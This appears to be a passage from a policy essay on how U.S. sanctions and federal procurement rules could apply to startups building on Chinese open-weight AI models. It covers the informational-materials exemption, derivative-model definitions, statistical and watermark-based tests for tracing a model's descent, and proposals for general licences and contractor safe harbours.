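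The most useful of those exemptions, 50 U.S.C. 1702(b)(3), stops the President from using emergency powers to regulate, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of any information or informational materials, whether commercial or not and in any format. Congress added it in 1988 and widened it in 1994.

Courts applied the exemption to TikTok in 2020. President Trump had declared the Chinese-owned video app a threat, and the Commerce Department was about to forbid American app stores to offer it and American companies to carry its traffic. Judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the restrictions. The government argued that it was regulating business services, not people's videos. The judges answered that without those services Americans could no longer exchange videos with people abroad, so the government was indirectly regulating informational materials. The rulings were preliminary,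 and President Biden withdrew the order before an appeals court decided the question.

The rulings protected the videos people sent through TikTok. Neither judge held that the app itself was informational material, and a model's weights are in some ways more like the app than the videos.

The startup's lawyers would argue that the exemption's words "any information" cover weights, because weights are a file of numbers that can be carried on a disk like any other file. They would add that the law's own examples include CD-ROMs, which often carried software. The government would reply that people run weights to get work done rather than read them, and that Congress was thinking of books and films when it wrote the exemption.

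*United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011) gives the government some support. The Third Circuit upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had supplied planning software to Iran, and deferred to a Treasury rule that limits the exemption to works complete at the time of the transaction. A 2024 Supreme Court decision ended that kind of deference, so a court would now have to interpret the law for itself.

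Even under the Treasury's rule, a free download of published weights is more likely to be lawful than not, because the weights are complete when the startup downloads them and are the same for every customer. The startup could not pay in advance for the next version or have the maker adapt it, and the support contract would fall outside the exemption anyway. A company that relied on the exemption for a free download and lost could still face a large fine, because the maximum civil penalty is the greater of twice the transaction's value and a fixed sum, which was about $378,000 in 2025.

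### If federal contracts exclude derivative models

A procurement rule would not affect the startup's private business. The startup could keep the model, update it and pay for support, but it could not sell the result to the agencies the rule covers.

One such order already requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. Homeland Security issued it on 24 July and disclosed it in October (Nagle, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, 2026). The order covers DeepSeek and its affiliates rather than Chinese developers in general, so the startup could still sell to the veterans' hospital, but it would need an exception if its model came from DeepSeek. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek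 AI*, 2026). That wording clearly covers a product that runs on DeepSeek's weights, and it might also cover an ordinary program that a developer wrote with DeepSeek's help, even though the finished program contains no AI.

Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill, which is not yet law, is more explicit. According to Zhou, its "derivative models" are those whose weights, parameters or training outputs come substantially from a restricted system through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory) or merging. The startup's fine-tuned model would easily meet that definition, so the startup could not argue that it had developed the model. The section would apply only to the Defense Department, while the China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would apply to the whole federal government and would also cover any software that relies on a restricted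 model.

Neither proposal depends on whether a maker practises extraction. The ten companies that Zhou lists under section 1651 include Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and Xiaomi, which the September advisory did not accuse, but omit StepFun, which it did accuse. A maker's models would stay on the list even if it stopped extracting.

### How could anyone prove a model's descent?

Investigators can identify a fine-tuned model quite reliably if they can inspect its weights. Training starts from random numbers, and fine-tuning usually changes the parent's numbers only a little. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. The units inside a layer of a model have no natural order, so a developer can rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If two developers trained their models separately,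 unit 17 in one should resemble unit 17 in the other no more than it resembles any other unit. The test compares the two models as they are, then shuffles one of them *T* times and repeats the comparison. If *m* of the shuffled copies look at least as similar as the original did, the probability of a match this good arising by chance is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+T}$$

If none of 999 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, *p* is 0.001. Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. They also developed a version that still works if someone has rearranged the units to hide the connection.

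But the startup keeps its weights private, so the Army would have to demand access or judge by the model's answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena sent the same prompts to a suspected derived model and its possible parent, then checked whether the two chose the same next token more often than unrelated models did. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the test's positive results were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. At the middle of those ranges, it would catch 85 of 100 derived models and wrongly flag about seven others. That is good enough for deciding which suppliers to question, but a poor basis for cancelling a contract. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3.

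Distillation is harder to trace because the student model can start from different weights. Suppose the startup uses its Chinese model to write 50,000 training conversations and adds them to 950,000 others to fine-tune an American model. Comparing weights would correctly show that the new model descends from the American one. But the Chinese model wrote 5% of the fine-tuning conversations, and a contracting officer would have to decide whether that makes the new model "substantially" derived from the Chinese one.

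A watermark could reveal that one model was trained on another's output. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) found that when 5% of a student model's fine-tuning text was watermarked, researchers with access to the student's weights could detect this, with a probability below 1 in 100,000 of getting such a result by chance. But the method works only if the teacher's text was watermarked, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls how it picks its words and can leave the watermark out.

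Without a watermark, investigators have to rely on writing style. In 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, trained classifiers to recognise several companies' models and reported a false-positive rate of 0.04%. When tested on texts from DeepSeek's R1, the classifiers attributed 74.2% of them to OpenAI. The low false-positive rate shows that the classifiers were good at sorting text from models they were trained on, but it doesn't measure how often a model comes to sound like ChatGPT by training on ordinary web pages, which is the rate that matters for accusing anyone of distillation.

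### Why companies drop models they may lawfully use

Companies that can't tell what a rule covers often avoid anything it might cover. GitHub removed code that the Treasury later said Americans could publish. Zhou expects the proposed procurement rules to have a similar chilling effect on companies that sell to federal agencies or regulated industries.

The contract rules are already unclear. A standard clause bars federal contractors from supplying a product excluded by this kind of order, or using one in performing the contract, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. An article in the National Law Review, about an earlier order against the Swiss software company Acronis, says contractors must "speculate" about what counts as prohibited use. It is hard to say whether a contractor would break the rule by using DeepSeek to draft an internal memo about the contract.

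Even a clear rule would affect customers outside the government. Suppose the startup must spend $150,000 a year to maintain a second version of its software on an American model for the Army hospital. If moving every customer to that model would instead add $100,000 a year to its costs, it would make sense to drop the Chinese model altogether. The Army would then have changed which model private clinics use, although nobody had decided that it should.

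### General licences, safe harbours and better records

If the Treasury imposes sanctions, it could prevent much of the confusion by issuing a general licence the same day. Such a licence permits a class of transactions for everyone, without individual applications. It could allow Americans to use, modify and host weights that are free to download, to report flaws and to receive free security fixes, while still forbidding payments to the maker. There is some precedent for treating published weights separately. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* reports that the rule, a since-rescinded set of export controls, exempted them.

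A general licence would weaken the penalty somewhat, because the maker would keep its American users and the fame they bring. The Treasury could limit the licence to versions published before the sanctions. That would protect companies that had already built on the model and deny the maker an American audience for its next one. But those companies couldn't update the model when someone found a flaw, and the informational-materials exemption might protect downloads of the next version anyway. Allowing security fixes but no other new versions would help, if the maker released the fixes separately.

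For procurement, Congress could protect a contractor that made a reasonable inquiry and kept proper records, even if a test later linked its product to a restricted model. The standard clause already requires only a reasonable inquiry into information the contractor has, with no outside audit. TechRepublic recommends recording each model's source, version, licence, hosting location, owner and file hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single number in the weights will almost certainly change it. A contractor can therefore use a hash to prove that it has the exact model it says it has, but not to show that two different models are related.

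Since December 2025, federal guidance has required contractors to tell agencies how their AI models were built, trained or modified, but it excludes open-source models, as Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* explains. Extending the guidance to open-source models would give a contracting officer the startup's own account of what its model was derived from.

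Congress should also treat fine-tuning and distillation differently when it defines a derivative model. Companies can follow a rule about models that start from restricted weights, and inspectors can check compliance. For distillation, Congress could require contractors to disclose any restricted model they knowingly used to produce training data, and set what share of the training data counts as substantial. Otherwise, the startup could replace its Chinese model with an American one and still not know whether it may sell to the Army.
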